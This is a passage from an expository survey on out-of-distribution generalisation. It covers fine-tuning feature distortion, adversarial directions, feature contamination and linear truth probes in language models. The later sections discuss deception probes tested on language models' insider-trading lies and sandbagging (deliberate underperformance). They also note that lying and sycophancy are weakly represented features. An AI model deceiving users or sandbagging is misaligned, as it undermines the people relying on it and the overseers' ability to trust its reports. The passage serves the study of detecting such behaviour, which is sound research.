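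*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) provides some further evidence from three Llama models fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse answers. On one instruction-following task, their average accuracy fell from 40.1% to 37.1% when the level of spurious correlation in the fine-tuning data was raised from 10% to 90%. The model with 70 billion parameters lost 4.2 points and the one with 3 billion lost 1.6, so greater size did not reduce the loss in this case.

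### How fine-tuning distorts features

Even when pre-training supplies good features for unfamiliar inputs, fine-tuning can spoil them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain this with a linear model that has two layers,

f(x) = v·(Bx).

The matrix B turns the input into k features, and the *head* v combines them into a prediction. Pre-training supplies B, while v usually starts at random values or at zero. *Linear probing* trains only v, while *full fine-tuning* trains both B and v.

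For squared loss, the gradient with respect to B from one example is 2(v·Bx − y)vxᵀ. Each row is a multiple of the input x, so training never changes Bu for a direction u orthogonal to every training input. But the head v adapts to the changed features of the training inputs, and its new weights also act on the unchanged features in unseen directions.

An example with one feature shows the effect. Let the true rule be y = x₁ + x₂, let pre-training supply the perfect feature B = (1, 1), and let the only training input be (1, 0), with label 1. With infinitesimally small steps, full fine-tuning keeps v² − b₁² constant, where b₁ is the first entry of B. Together with v·b₁ = 1, this determines where it ends:

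| Initial head | Final head | Final B | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | (1.27, 1) | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.85 | (0.35, 1) | 1 | 2.85 |

The correct prediction for (0, 1) is 1. Linear probing gets it right from any starting point, because B stays at (1, 1) and the head must become 1. In the single-layer theorem, the orthogonal part of the weights never changes, but in this example the overall weight on the second input changes whenever the head does, because it is the product of the head and a fixed entry of B.

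Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound. Let L be the mean squared error on shifted inputs, which must vary in every direction, and let σ be the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ] for those inputs. At every moment of fine-tuning,

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖)/(1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

The angle θ measures how far the pre-trained features are from covering the unseen directions, w* contains the true weights, and ε is the error in the pre-trained features. The quantity φ measures how badly the initial head v₀ matches the ideal head v*, with φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − ‖v*‖⁴|. The bound holds throughout training because the two layers change together, so stopping early does not help. A head that starts far from v* can approach it only if the features of the training inputs also change a lot, which produces errors on those inputs instead.

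The bound is of little use unless the pre-trained features are nearly perfect. With 100 features, true weights of length 1, a head that starts at zero and the most favourable angle, the first term in the brackets is 0.025, so the bound is positive only if ε is below 0.025. A companion theorem shows that as the features approach perfection, the shifted error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has the lower error on the reference distribution because it can correct imperfect features, which linear probing can't do.

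### Fitting the head first

The middle row of the table suggests training the head alone first, then fine-tuning everything. Kumar and colleagues prove that this gives zero error on shifted data when the features are perfect. The proof covers only the easiest case, because fitting the head then leaves no training error for fine-tuning to correct. They also tested the method on deep networks, using six reference datasets and ten shifted ones. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

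| Data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Head first, then full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet (sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, whose designers had tried to replicate the original datasets. Full fine-tuning's accuracy on the shifted data rose only to 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, when its stopping point and learning rate were chosen using that data, which a developer would not normally have.

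Measurements of the features support part of the explanation. On photographs of animals, full fine-tuning moved the features of reference images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but the difference is small for a theory in which features in unseen directions don't move at all. Real shifted images presumably also vary in familiar directions. Fitting the head first reduced both movements to about 0.001, which is stronger evidence that this remedy works by preserving features.

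Fitting the head first does not address bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it did not improve effective robustness on their artificial in-support shifts. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a better head protects only the predictions that the fine-tuning data do not determine.

Later tests of fitting the head first have had mixed results. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found that when each participant adapts a shared model to its own data, fitting the head first consistently beat the other methods of adaptation and distorted the features less. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that when target data are scarce, fine-tuning a whole vision transformer often lowers its performance noticeably, even after fitting the head first.

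*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) describes a case in which fitting the head first does not work well. The network already has all the features it needs except one. A head fitted at that point compensates for the missing feature by giving the existing ones the wrong weights. Fine-tuning then starts from those weights, and in the paper's experiment it failed to reach zero test error.

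They instead let the head learn much faster than the features, so that it keeps readjusting as the missing feature develops. They prove that, in the limit of an infinitely fast head and with a new neuron that starts very small, the network learns the missing feature and keeps the others intact. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the input dimension, regardless of how many features pre-training supplied. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and orthogonal features. The training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so the result shows how to preserve features but does not measure robustness to a shift.

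Changing the earlier training data can also protect what a model has learned. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses a two-layer linear network that learns a specialised skill after pre-training. Neither the pre-training data nor the later fine-tuning data vary in the directions this skill uses. Mixing some of the specialised data into pre-training makes the skill more robust to later fine-tuning, and a small share can be enough if the specialised data vary widely in those directions.

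### Pre-training as a penalty

Pre-training can also influence a fine-tuned model when its predictions are reset to zero before fine-tuning. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study *diagonal linear networks*, in which each input has its own weight, built from products of parameters in two layers. Before fine-tuning, they set all the overall weights to zero but keep the size of the first-layer parameters. Fine-tuning then selects the exact fit that minimises a sum of penalties, one for each feature. Features that the model used in pre-training have larger first-layer parameters and get a weaker penalty.

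We can apply their formula to the duplicated features c and s. Suppose pre-training gave c a weight of 1 and s a weight of 0. Suppose also that both layers began pre-training at equal scale, with an overall scale of 0.1, and that the second layer restarts at zero. (In practice it would restart slightly above zero, because the gradient could vanish at zero.) If c and s always agree in the fine-tuning data and their weights must add up to 1, the final weights are about 0.85 and 0.15. After s flips, the prediction for c = 1 is 0.69, compared with 0 for the minimum-norm solution. If pre-training had given the weight of 1 to s instead, the prediction would be −0.69.

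Pre-training again affects only the choices that the fine-tuning data leave open, because every candidate must fit those data exactly. In the single-layer theorem the old weights remain as a fixed offset, whereas here they make the model more likely to rely on some features than others. Anguita and colleagues also found that the scale of the initial weights before pre-training affected how well image networks and small transformers generalised after fine-tuning, though they did not test spurious features.

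## Unconstrained directions inside neural networks

The linear theorem also holds for the first layer of a fully connected nonlinear network. Each neuron in that layer takes the dot product of the whole input x with its weight vector w. As in the two-layer linear model of Kumar and colleagues, the gradient for w on each training example is a multiple of x, however many layers follow. Plain gradient descent without a penalty therefore leaves the part of w orthogonal to the training inputs at its initial value. The argument does not apply to later layers, because their inputs change during training.

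### Perturbations orthogonal to the data

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out what these leftover weights do in the network

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x),

where the sum runs over m hidden neurons. The function max(0, z) is the *ReLU*. A neuron is *active* when wᵢ·x is positive, and otherwise it adds nothing to the score. Only the first layer is trainable. The output weights uᵢ stay at +1/√m or −1/√m, with random signs, and the entries of each wᵢ start as independent normal numbers with variance 1/d. The training inputs lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ unconstrained dimensions.

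Weights that training leaves unchanged can change a prediction. Suppose the second feature is zero throughout training, so each neuron's second weight keeps its random initial value. Two neurons are active at the input (1, 0). One has weights (2, 1) and raises the score, and the other has weights (1, 3) and lowers it. Ignoring the factor 1/√m, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. At (1, 0.6) it is 2.6 − 2.8 = −0.2, so the predicted class changes.

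The size of this effect depends on the gradient of the score with respect to the input. If k neurons are active at an input in the reference subspace, the orthogonal part of that gradient very probably has a length between

√(kℓ/(2md)) and √(2kℓ/(md)).

With 784 features, 32-dimensional data and half the neurons active, these bounds are 0.49 and 0.98. If the data spanned 700 dimensions, the bounds would be 0.16 and 0.33, so lower-dimensional data leave the network more exposed. The leftover weights of a linear model depend on the same ratio, ℓ/d.

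An input with 784 features of size about 1 has length about 28. If the gradient stayed constant, a score of 3 would change sign after the input moved a distance of between 3 and 6. In a ReLU network the gradient can change as neurons switch on and off, so Melamed and colleagues construct a perturbation explicitly. For an input with a positive score, they add up the leftover weights of all neurons that lower the score and subtract those of all neurons that raise it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so moving in this direction increases the input to each score-lowering neuron and decreases the input to each score-raising one. The same direction works for every input with a positive score, though the distance needed varies.

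If k′ active neurons oppose the current score, the required distance is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ).

This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which for 784 features allows no more than three hidden neurons. The constant is also large. If k′ is a quarter of m and nearly all directions are unconstrained, the bound is about 45 times the score, whereas a first-order estimate for the same direction gives about twice the score when half the neurons are active. The theorem establishes that the mechanism exists in a nonlinear network, but not how much it contributes to a real network's fragility.

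### Smaller initial weights and a ridge penalty

The upper bound on the gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights. Reducing the variance of these weights from 1/d to 1/(2d²) keeps the orthogonal part of the gradient below 1/√d, or 0.036 for 784 features. Changing the sign of a score near 1 then requires a perturbation about as long as the input.

A ridge penalty multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, as in the linear case. With ηλ = 0.001 and 784 features, the gradient falls below the same limit after about 3,700 steps.

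Melamed and colleagues also tested networks that their theory does not cover. In one experiment, they trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the networks harder to fool with perturbations orthogonal to that subspace, and with unrestricted perturbations. The smaller weights had almost no effect on robustness to perturbations within the subspace, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, they trained a five-layer network on seven points on a diagonal line. With standard initial weights, the network's decision boundary ran close to the points. Dividing the initial weights by three or adding a penalty made the boundary cross the line almost at a right angle.

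Both remedies replace a random guess about the unseen directions with a guess of zero. This is right for a perturbation unrelated to the label, but it doesn't help with a new feature that is related to the label.

### How far this explains image networks

Real images do not lie exactly in a small subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions contain 95% of the variance, but the images still vary slightly along most of the remaining directions, so those directions are not unconstrained. Most image networks are also convolutional, so they apply the same small weight vectors to every patch of the image. The gradient for such a vector is a weighted sum of patches. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 values, and the patches in any varied collection of photographs almost certainly span all 27 dimensions, so no part of the first layer's weights should stay exactly frozen during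 training.

These networks are nevertheless sensitive in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed a network's answer, then for the shortest one orthogonal to the first, and so on. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly with each new direction. For a normally trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only after the 50th direction. *Adversarial training*, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images, moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the test accuracy. This fits the view that ordinary training leaves many directions poorly controlled, but the experiment did not measure how much the training images vary along them.

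Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images had an effective dimension of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of the same class. In CLIP, the dimension was about the same for a prompt of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks, those with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate under attack.

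The figure of 3,060 may be another measure of the network's sensitivity to small changes rather than an explanation of it. Random noise already varies in every dimension, so if a small adjustment is enough to make the network confident, the adjusted images will vary in almost every dimension too. The correlation across networks is more informative, though it does not establish which property causes the other.

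### New inputs in the null space

Besides responding to directions it should ignore, a network can also fail because its learned features barely respond to what is distinctive about the shifted data. The *null space* of a layer's weight matrix contains every change to the layer's input that leaves its output, before any nonlinearity, the same.

In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) identify a failure they call *null-space occupancy*, in which test data from a new domain lie in the null space of the features learned from the source data. They find it in multiple networks across five datasets: rotated digits (RotatedMNIST), wildlife photographs from different locations (TerraIncognita), and three collections that include drawings, paintings or other renditions of objects (PACS, DomainNet and ImageNet-R). They also use it to analyse networks trained on poisoned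 data (data an attacker has tampered with).

A related score makes the idea concrete. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, use it to detect unfamiliar inputs. As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, describe it, the score is the share of a feature vector's length that lies inside the principal subspace of the training features:

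‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.

The score of a feature vector h is ‖Ph‖/‖h‖, where P projects onto the subspace in which the training features vary. If they vary only along the first coordinate, the vector (3, 4) scores 3/5 = 0.6. Ben Ammar and colleagues found that, in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the features of unfamiliar inputs became nearly orthogonal to those of the training data.

The remedy that Idnani and colleagues tested is to project a network's intermediate representations onto the span of the directions that give the highest training accuracy. They report consistent improvements on shifted data. (*Quantifying Overfitting* (2023) describes their method differently, as training the weights with orthogonal gradient descent to reduce null-space occupancy.)

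The linear theory suggests why projection might work. For a linear layer with weights w, w·(Ph) = (Pw)·h, so projecting the features has the same effect as deleting the weights outside the subspace. The improvements indicate that the later layers respond to the discarded components in a harmful way, since projection would change nothing if those layers ignored them. Projection cannot recover information that the features have lost, and it will keep a spurious feature that raises training accuracy.

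When a classifier has more features than classes, its final layer always discards some information. With 512 features and ten classes, at least 502 dimensions have no effect on the class scores. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) point out in *FEVER-OOD* that moving along these dimensions also leaves the *energy score* unchanged, because this common test for unfamiliar inputs uses only the class scores. Yet *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* finds that the feature components with the least influence on the output separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the full feature vectors do.

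Training may also remove information about the shift before it reaches the final layer. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised training on a single domain discards all domain-specific information. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a similar collapse, in which features shrink into a small subspace that separates the classes and lose their sensitivity to changes of domain. Adding a training loss that restores this sensitivity improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs on eight benchmarks.

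In their proof, Yang and colleagues treat training as information-bottleneck optimisation, which keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest. Plain gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach that optimum. In the two-layer network above, the leftover weights keep responding to directions outside the data no matter how long training continues.

Tests on intermediate layers suggest that networks lose some useful information, but not all of it. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compares classifiers trained on earlier layers with a retrained last layer. When trained without shifted examples, the earlier-layer classifiers improved accuracy under shift by 7% on coloured digits and 20% on CelebA. Some useful information was therefore easier to extract before the last layer.

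If an unfamiliar input produces almost no signal that the final layer uses, the prediction depends mainly on the bias, so many different inputs should get the same answer. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions do approach a constant as inputs move farther from the training data. A linear model has no such tendency, and its predicted price for a house at (t, t) is still 2t however large t becomes.

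### Feature contamination

In both kinds of failure so far, the new data contain something that training did not control. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show in *Feature Contamination* that a network can fail even when the training inputs vary in every relevant direction and there is no spurious correlation.

In this model, core features determine the label, and background features are independent of it. All the features are orthogonal, which excludes the camera-glitch failure that Nagarajan and colleagues studied, where the irrelevant line shared a colour channel with the object. The background features take values between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 after the shift, while the core features stay the same.

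Suppose one core feature equals the label, ±1, and two background features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a linear model that starts at zero, the first gradient step is proportional to the average of yx. The background contributions from the two classes cancel, so the step points along (1, 0, 0).

ReLU neurons break this cancellation. During training, a typical neuron becomes active mainly for one class, and examples from the other class then have no influence on its weights. A neuron that responds only to positive examples moves along their average, (1, ½, ½). One that responds only to negative examples moves along (−1, ½, ½). If the first raises the score and the second lowers it, the predictions are:

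| Input (core, background, background) | Label | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The network classifies every training input correctly. After the shift, the negative background switches both neurons off, including the one that would have detected the core feature. The example depends on the background features having a positive average in training. If they averaged zero within each class, neither neuron would have learned them.

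Zhang and colleagues prove the general result for wide two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns. After training, the background features contribute about as much as the core features in a constant fraction of the neurons, up to logarithmic factors. With linear functions in place of the ReLUs, each background weight stays at most about 1/√d, roughly its initial size. The theorem still holds with a small ridge penalty, because the training data keep pushing the background weights up. In simulations, the effect also appeared with other activation functions and with adaptive optimisers.

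The theorem measures error by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · score), which is close to zero on the reference distribution and substantial after the shift. But a score of zero already gives a hinge loss of 1, so the theorem shows that confidence falls, not necessarily that the answer is wrong.

Evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the features of pre-trained models such as CLIP, then fitted linear classifiers to the copied features. The copies performed about as well as the originals on reference data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between standard and pre-trained models. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the shortfall, because the original and the copy should share them.

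Directions missing from the reference data could explain the copying experiment's result just as well as feature contamination. Training a student network to match its teacher on reference images doesn't constrain it to match the teacher on other images. Even a linear student, trained on inputs from a subspace, would keep its initial weights in every direction orthogonal to that subspace. The experiment therefore shows that good features are hard to transfer using reference data alone, but it doesn't identify the cause.

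In a more specific test, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 images with added red borders that were unrelated to the labels. Visualisations of its features differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the original images. Contamination predicts this difference, but the comparison was visual and did not measure lost accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting training to the subspace of the core features, and they see Idnani and colleagues' projection method as consistent with this. Finding this subspace without already knowing which features are core remains an open problem.

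### Which parts of the linear explanation survive

Training data leave more predictions undetermined in a neural network than in a linear model, and something else has to settle them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show that infinitely many processes can match the same training data within a fixed tolerance and still differ without limit outside the range of those data. For example, the functions x and x + max(0, x − 1) agree between 0 and 1, but at x = 3 they equal 3 and 5. In a linear model with one input and no bias, a single nonzero training input spans the input space, so one example fixes the slope and every other prediction. A nonlinear model's predictions can remain undetermined wherever there are no examples, even if the training inputs span the whole input space.

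We cannot reliably tell which process is correct from performance within the training range. Aguilar and colleagues find that the choice of features, label representation and model class controls how a model extrapolates but hardly affects its performance on familiar data. In their experiments, the right features were necessary but not sufficient for good extrapolation.

Initial weights stay frozen in unconstrained directions of a fully connected first layer, but a direction inside a deeper network can look unused even though training shaped it. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examines a direction that transformers use for tasks outside the training distribution. Its overlap with the subspace for familiar tasks was far above chance early in training but no higher than chance by the end, so the network learned this separation rather than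 inheriting it from its random initial weights. Removing the direction raised the loss on unfamiliar tasks by up to 0.28 nats (the units of the logistic loss), while removing random orthogonal directions barely raised it. So in a deep network, one has to test a direction's effect on predictions to find out whether training shaped it, even if it is nearly orthogonal to the familiar features.

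## Linear probes on language models

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on these vectors while the language model stays unchanged.

To build a probe for false statements, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They run the language model on each sentence and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, because its activations can reflect the whole sentence. They then subtract the average activation vector and fit a logistic regression to the labels. The resulting weight vector is a candidate *truth direction*. A deception probe is trained the same way, but on honest and deceptive answers from a language model, and its input is often the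 average activation over the whole answer.

Most studies measure a probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

Probes are a good test of the linear account because their training sets are small and uniform, while their inputs have thousands of dimensions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 sentences about cities. The model has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so at least 2,980 directions were unconstrained. They ran Adam for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. If the decay acts directly on the weights, as in a common variant of Adam, each step removes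 0.01% of each weight. After training, about 90% of each initial weight remains, plus whatever the data and the optimiser add.

Activations have so many dimensions that a probe could fit its training labels even if the activations contained nothing about truth, so it must be judged on new statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore depend on structure the language model learned in training.

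### Statements that contain "not"

Early truth probes often failed on negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traces this to a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. One direction in it, the *general* truth direction, separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated. The other, the *polarity-sensitive* direction, also separates them, but its sign reverses for negated statements.

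Let y be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. If both directions matter equally, an affirmative statement has coordinates (y, y) and a negated one has (y, −y). The table compares the minimum-norm probe trained only on affirmative statements, with weights (½, ½), to the one trained on both kinds, with weights (1, 0).

| Statement | Label | Coordinates | Affirmative only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
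| Berlin is the capital of Germany | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is the capital of Germany | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not the capital of Germany | 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | −1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

In affirmative statements the two coordinates always move together, like the duplicated features c and s earlier, and negated statements supply the missing variation.

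The formula from the earlier change-of-units example also applies here. If the polarity-sensitive coordinate is k times as large as the general one, the affirmative probe gives a negated statement a score of y(1 − k²)/(1 + k²). It therefore misclassifies negated statements when k is above 1 and classifies them correctly when k is below 1, even though its training data contained no negated statements.

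Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from affirmative and negated statements and built a classifier from them. It separated true from false factual statements with 94% accuracy and did equally well on lies that language models told in realistic scenarios. Their conference presentation lists the accuracy on lies as 93.8%, with a margin of 1.5 points, over 52 scenarios. An earlier version of the results listed it as 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. They found the two-dimensional structure in four models from three families.

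Poulis and colleagues argue that this structure is specific to one stage of the model's computation. They trained a probe on affirmative statements at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probes almost completely reversed true and false, but it recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7 the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction was dominant.

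These shares fit the formula for k. If the two directions are orthogonal, k² is the ratio of their shares. This ratio is about 4.2 at layer 7, so the predicted score for a true negated statement is −0.6. The predicted score is 0 at layer 12 and positive after that. The affirmative sentences do not separate the two coordinates at any layer, but the coordinates' relative size changes with depth and determines whether the probe happens to classify negated statements correctly.

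The text around a statement also affects the direction a probe learns. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new probes' weight vectors pointed in quite different directions from the old ones (their cosine similarity was low). In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly orthogonal in early layers and converged in the middle ones.

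### Features that track truth in only some datasets

Negation is one case of a wider problem, which *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes using two features. The feature f⁺ correlates with truth in two datasets, while f⁻ correlates with truth in the first and with falsehood in the second. Training a probe on only the first dataset does not favor f⁺ over f⁻.

Their example of f⁻ is close association. Beijing is closely associated with China, so in a set of sentences like "The city of Beijing is in China", the true ones pair the more closely associated places. When each sentence contains "not", the false ones do. The probability that a language model assigns to a text behaves similarly. For LLaMA-2-70B, log probability correlated with truth at 0.85 for affirmative sentences about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones. For sentences about the meaning of Spanish words, the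 correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

To test how well probability could substitute for truth, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on the affirmative Spanish sentences but worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth were negatively correlated. So a probe that is very accurate on one dataset may be measuring plausibility rather than truth.

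Adding the opposite of each statement to the training set improved accuracy on other datasets. For negated city sentences, most of the gain came on other sentences with "not", as expected. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along its opposite. More surprisingly, training on both forms improved accuracy on datasets unrelated to numbers. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the probes trained this way exceeded 95% on the affirmative Spanish sentences. A plausible reason is that a probe trained on both forms can't rely on features such as "the first number is bigger", so it learns a direction closer to truth in general.

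Marks and Tegmark also replaced logistic regression with the *mass-mean* probe, whose weight vector is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. This vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component in unconstrained directions. The probe doesn't solve the negation problem, because when the training set has only affirmative statements, the weight vector is (2, 2k), which points in the same direction as the minimum-norm solution.

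The mass-mean probe was better than the logistic probe at changing the language model's behaviour. Each probe's direction was added to the activations of false statements, and the effect was scored by how far the model moved towards calling them true, where 0 means no change and 1 means as confident as for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on affirmative city sentences, the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well.

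A probe's accuracy can even rise while its influence falls. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the "larger than" ones raised accuracy on the Spanish sentences but lowered the mass-mean score from 0.71 to 0.26. An accurate probe may therefore use a direction that has little effect on the model's answers.

### Which of two confounded features wins

If every code sample in a training set has Spanish text and every prose sample is in English, a probe that learns to separate the two classes could be detecting either whether a sample is code or what language its text is in. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code will show which.

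Researchers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to test which of two correlated features a linear probe follows. They studied 37 features of text, including language, tone, sentence length, harmful advice and lying. They were able to build 663 pairs of features, and trained on each pair with the correlation running both ways. They then fitted a single number to each feature, its *strength*, and used the difference between two features' strengths to predict which one the probe would follow. On pairs left out of the fit, this prediction was correct 96.5% of the time, and the difference explained 85% of the variation in how strongly the probe followed the feature.

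A feature's strength for a probe depended mostly on how far the feature moved the average activations, and the linear account predicts as much. Suppose two features move the activations by ±a and ±b along orthogonal directions, and always agree in training. The mass-mean weights are then proportional to (a, b). On an input where the features disagree, (a, −b), the score is proportional to

a² − b².

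When the two features conflict, the larger one determines the prediction, and the margin is the difference between their squared sizes. With a = 3 for language and b = 2 for code, the score is 3² − 2² = 5 in favour of language. The probes in the experiment used a different training rule, so the formula explains the pattern only approximately.

Lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest features at every depth of the model. If the lies in a training set also differ from the honest answers in tone or format, a probe will probably learn that difference instead. Making the lies more blatant barely helped, and neither did naming the intended feature in the prompt, although the same instruction usually worked when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. A probe reads activations that the model has already computed, and the instruction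 hardly changed how the model represented the passage.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Language models wrote the passages and ran much of the analysis. The researchers are about 80% confident that their overall account is right. The contests also use perfect correlations, whereas a real dataset may contain a few counterexamples that favour the weaker feature.

### Choosing directions that transfer

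A probe can fail on a new kind of deception even when its training activations contain all the information needed to detect it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on answers in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played a role that might call for deception. They tested these probes on two sets of answers about insider trading, Report and Confirm, and on *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

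They projected the activations onto the first 100 *principal components*, the eigenvectors of the training covariance matrix in order of decreasing variance. A logistic regression trained on the target data within these 100 dimensions reached AUROCs of 0.936 on Report, 0.950 on Confirm and 0.869 on sandbagging, so the dimensions retained the information needed for classification. The probe trained on role-playing reached 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606.

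Next, a greedy search for a better subset started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved a probe trained on role-playing and tested on the target data. It stopped after an average of 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for sandbagging. The search used target labels to pick the components but not to fit the weights, and the final score came from target examples that the search had not used.

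| Components available to the probe trained on role-playing | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components picked by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Greedy subset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Simpler ways of choosing these components did not work consistently. The components with the most variance matched the greedy subset only on Confirm, where even the original probe did well. Those with the largest weights in the role-playing probe did no better than all the activations. Those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target data worked on Report but scored below chance on sandbagging.

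That last failure looks odd, since the ranking uses the answers to the test. Three invented directions show how it can happen:

| Direction | Link with deception in training | Link in the target data | Source ranking | Target ranking | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong, positive | None | Keeps it | Drops it | Adds noise |
| B | Strong, positive | Strong, negative | Keeps it | Keeps it | Reverses answers |
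| C | Weak, positive | Strong, positive | Drops it | Keeps it | Helps |

Both rankings use the absolute size of the weights, so neither shows whether a link keeps its sign. Direction B is what Marks and Tegmark call f⁻, and C is an f⁺ that happens to be weak in the training data. The greedy search avoids B because it tests each component with the weight that component would have if fitted on the role-playing data.

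Role-playing answers vary along all 100 components, so a lack of variance isn't the problem here either. The problem is that the answers include no examples in which deception and the other features of a role-playing answer occur separately, so a probe can combine all these features and still score well on similar data.

The 19 components in the table came from a method that needs no target data. For each component, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. The method closed 78% of the gap to the greedy result on Report and 25% on sandbagging. It is promising, but the evidence comes from one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether changing a component affects the model's behaviour as its description implies.

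### General and domain-specific directions

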